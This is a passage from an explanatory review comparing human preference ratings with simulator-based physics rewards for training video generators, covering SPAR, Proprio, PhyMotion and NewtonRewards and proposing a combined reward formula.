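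| SPAR | 20 questionnaires with ratings from 1 to 5 | Physics averaged 4.08, compared with 4.00 for WMReward and 3.66 for a randomly selected clip |
| Proprio | 330 responses about 64 pairs | People preferred the lower-error or refined clip on physics about 67% of the time |

These results suggest that people can recognise better physics even if they could not have specified it. The strongest evidence is a separate test of PhyMotion's scores, in which six annotators compared 1,200 pairs of clips. The scores agreed with the annotators' choices about 80% of the time, while existing automatic measures mostly agreed 50 to 66% of the time. VideoReward's motion score correlated at only 0.16 with these choices, compared with 0.38 for PhyMotion. For human movement, a simulator therefore predicted people's judgments better than a reward model trained on preference labels did.

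It is less clear that better physics made people prefer the tuned generator, because its clips also scored 25% higher than before on VideoReward's measure of visual quality. People didn't rate clips from the version tuned on VideoReward, so the ratings don't show whether they would prefer clips from a generator trained on physics to clips from one trained on preferences.

Proprio provides a better check on the influence of appearance, because the researchers asked about visual quality separately. People preferred Proprio's clips on visual quality in about half of the comparisons, with the other votes split between the competing clip and neither. They therefore favoured Proprio on appearance too, but less strongly than on physics. To test how well Proprio chooses clips, the researchers compared low-error clips with high-error ones, so the advantage over an average clip may be smaller. SPAR's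 gap of 0.08 from WMReward comes from 120 ratings per method and could easily be due to chance, but its improvement over a random clip was much larger.

Physical rewards are also hard to evaluate with human raters, because people give no credit for corrections they can't see. A physical reward could therefore improve a model's physics as intended without its videos winning more comparisons.

Le and colleagues avoid this problem by testing NewtonRewards only against simulations and recordings. Their results show that the motion became more accurate, but not whether people liked the clips as much as before.

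### Dividing the work between people and instruments

Measurements can't replace human judgment for most prompts, because the rewards cover only a few kinds of motion. NewtonRewards covers single objects under constant forces, PhyMotion leaves out the objects that people handle, and none of the rewards measures whether tea is as thick as the prompt says. PhyMotion also assumes a flat floor. Adding the shape of a staircase to its simulator raised the average contact score for real recordings of stair climbing from 0.75 to 0.90, so the standard version had been penalising correct movement.

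People and instruments could instead do different jobs. People are good at noticing objects that vanish, actions that don't match the prompt and pictures that look wrong, while software is better at measuring speeds and forces. One way to combine them is to subtract a measured error from the reward learned from people:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{people}} - \lambda\,\frac{|g - 9.81|}{9.81}$$

Here $g$ is the effective gravity in the clip and $\lambda$ is the weight of the measurement. In the earlier example where 10% of raters notice the slow fall, clip B leads by 0.32. Its gravity is half the correct value, so clip A wins only if $\lambda$ is above 0.64. If B's gravity were only 10% too weak and nobody noticed, B would lead by 0.5, and $\lambda$ would have to exceed 5 for the physical error to outweigh B's prettier picture.

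A developer could avoid this by rejecting clips whose measured error is too large, then asking people to choose among the rest. But the filter works only in scenes where software can calculate what the motion should be. A developer would have to train on such scenes and hope that the improvement carries over to others.

*Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that divides the criteria in a similar way, with six separate reward models for visual quality, match with the prompt, amount of movement, motion coherence, human motion and physical plausibility. The motion-coherence reward penalises artificial slow motion, which is the problem with clip B. The plausibility reward covers glitches such as objects that vanish or overlap. Separate scores make it easier to see which criterion a clip fails, but a reward model for realistic speed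 does not measure speed directly. If it learned from people's ratings, it could fail to penalise the slow falls that people miss.

Qian and colleagues come closest to testing a combination of human and physical supervision. Mixing their automatic pairs with the 1,000 human-labelled ones gave a Physics-IQ score of 25.25, compared with 25.21 for the automatic pairs and supervised fine-tuning. They describe the two sources as complementary, but a 0.04-point difference is very weak evidence that this holds for physics. Both sets also consisted of rankings of whole clips, so the experiment did not test whether people should judge content and appearance while instruments correct the motion.
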